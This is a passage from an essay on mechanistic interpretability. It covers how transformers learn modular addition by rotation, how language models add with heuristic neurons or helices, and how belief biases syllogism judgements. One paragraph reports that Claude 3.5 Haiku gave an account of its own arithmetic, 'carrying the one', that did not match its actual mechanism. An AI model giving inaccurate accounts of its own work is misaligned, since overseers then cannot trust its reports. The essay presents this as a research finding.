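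Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found this algorithm in a one-layer transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. The model saw about 30 per cent of all pairs during training. It first memorised those pairs and failed on the rest, then much later became almost perfect on all pairs, a change known as grokking. The rotation circuit had been growing while the memorised answers still dominated the output. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that the network's internal complexity typically falls during grokking, as it appears to replace memorised examples with something more compact.

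Addition by rotation is only partly content-independent, because the network can handle new pairs of familiar numbers but not a new number. Each number needs its own learned embedding, in the right place on each circle, and no rule in the circuit could supply the angle for a new token. An induction head, by contrast, only needs to distinguish a new token from the others in order to match it.

Renaming the symbols shows how much narrower clock addition is than copying. Copying should work under any of the roughly 479 million ways to rename the 12 hours, but only four of these keep every sum on the clock true. One of the four multiplies each number by 5, wrapping around at 12, which turns 9 + 5 = 2 into 9 + 1 = 10. A method that also worked the same way under the other renamings would give wrong answers, so this narrowness isn't a defect.

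Once the network has the angles, though, it combines every pair in the same way and for the same reason. In Shea's graded scheme, this makes rotation much like the desert ant's navigation. Both apply generally to quantities of one kind, but to nothing else. The network uses a table of 113 embeddings and one procedure for combining them, whereas memorising every sum would take 12,769 entries.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that some networks don't learn this procedure and average the two numbers' vectors instead of multiplying their parts. The average points halfway between the two angles, which is enough to find the sum, but it gets shorter as the angles move apart. For 9 and 5, the average is half its full length. For 9 and 3, which are opposite each other, it is zero, and the network has to rely on its other circles. So the same procedure works better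 on some pairs than on others, even with perfect embeddings.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn ordinary addition as part of learning from general text. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined several open models and found no single algorithm for arithmetic. The models' circuits relied on a sparse set of MLP neurons, each of which responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and raises the logits of suitable answers. One neuron might respond when the result is within a certain range, and another when a number has a certain remainder after division. No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. For 36 + 59, some neurons favour results in the nineties and others favour results ending in 5, and only 95 fits both patterns. Disabling the neurons whose patterns matched a problem reduced accuracy on it more than disabling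 other neurons did.

This resembles the intermediate case between one rule and a lookup table. Each heuristic covers many sums, but it is right only because of the particular numbers that activate it. The model should therefore fail on a problem that the heuristics don't cover, even when it succeeds on similar ones. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) found uneven performance of this kind. Models based on GPT were more accurate on arithmetic with numbers that were common in the training text than with rarer ones, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points.

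Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a different account of three mid-sized models. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100, and add by a version of the rotation method. The two accounts overlap, because someone examining a circle of period 10 one neuron at a time would expect to find a neuron that responds to results ending in 5. Whether that neuron counts as a heuristic or as part of a rotation depends on whether the neurons for other last digits belong to the same pattern. An experimenter could test this by rotating the whole pattern by one step and checking whether every answer changes by one, including answers for numbers that weren't used to find the pattern.

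Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using two parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses a feature, an internal pattern of activation, that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. The nearest such answer to 92 is 95. This method needs no carrying, because it works whenever the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. But when asked how it got the answer, the model said it had carried the one, which is a reason not to treat a model's explanation as evidence of its mechanism.

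The step from 6 and 9 to 5 is content-specific, like an entry in a table. But the table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, and the model uses the same entries in many contexts. For example, they help it predict the year of a journal volume from the volume's number and the year the journal began, in text that contains no explicit sum. People who add on paper also memorise the sums of single digits and use them inside a more general procedure. The evidence from Claude comes from a simplified substitute for the model, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

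### What does a mixture of methods show?

The organisers of SemEval's 2026 competition on syllogisms call content-independent reasoning in language models "still largely disputed". They take content effects to suggest that formal reasoning in these models is inherently entangled with world knowledge. If so, a model that stops following a rule when the conclusion sounds wrong was never applying a purely formal rule.

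That inference does not follow if a network can use several methods at once, as Beckmann and Queloz argue it can. They describe a hierarchy of mechanisms, from memorised text and shallow correlations up to compact circuits that capture a principle, in which the higher mechanisms coexist with the lower ones. They think it is more useful to ask which mechanisms carry out a given task in a given model. On this view, an answer distorted by belief shows that a mechanism other than the compact circuit contributed, but leaves open what the circuit itself does. People show content effects too, and few would conclude from this that nobody can follow a rule of logic.

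Shea goes further and considers a mixture of content-specific steps and general procedures an advantage, because a hybrid system can use each where it works best. Content-specific steps need a lot of training, and new learning can overwrite them, but they give quick answers in familiar situations. General procedures work on new cases immediately, but they need more computation as the number of things they might combine grows. He argues that human concepts connect the two. The same concept of roast chestnuts can call up a smell, which is a content-specific step, and serve as a term in a deduction.

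The examples in language models fit this picture to different degrees. Claude's addition combines an estimate of the sum with its last digit, since neither is enough alone. In the syllogisms, belief and logic compete. Belief is a sensible guide to what to think about dogs, but the task was to judge whether a conclusion follows, and the model's answer apparently depends on both. Shea's case for a hybrid requires some way to use the right style for the task, and the content effect is a failure to do this. Written reasoning seems to provide part of that ability.

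*ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a hybrid system that rewrites each syllogism in a standard form and passes it to a conventional program, which checks only its form. In English, this eliminated the content effect on judgements of validity. Across several languages, the effect fell only from 4.2 to 3.1 points, but it reached zero when the system also translated the arguments into English. Since the program ignores what the words mean, the remaining bias must have entered during the rewriting. The system's success is weak evidence about whether the language model itself has a content-independent procedure.

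For the model alone, the crux is where belief enters. It might simply add its own contribution to the answer, which would leave the logical procedure as it was:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{valid})}{P(\text{invalid})} = f + b$$

Here $f$ depends on the argument's form and $b$ on how plausible the conclusion is. Plausibility might instead change the procedure itself, for example by making the suppression head attend less to a repeated term when the conclusion is absurd. Simple addition predicts that plausibility shifts this quantity by the same amount for valid and invalid arguments. Bertolazzi and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-14B, without written reasoning, give shifts of about 3.2 and 1.2. This is only weak evidence against simple addition, because the test set had 384 arguments and both figures depend on a handful of errors. Patching could test this more directly. The suppression head's output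 from a believable argument could be transplanted into an unbelievable one with the same form and repeated term. If this changed nothing, belief would have to be entering somewhere else.
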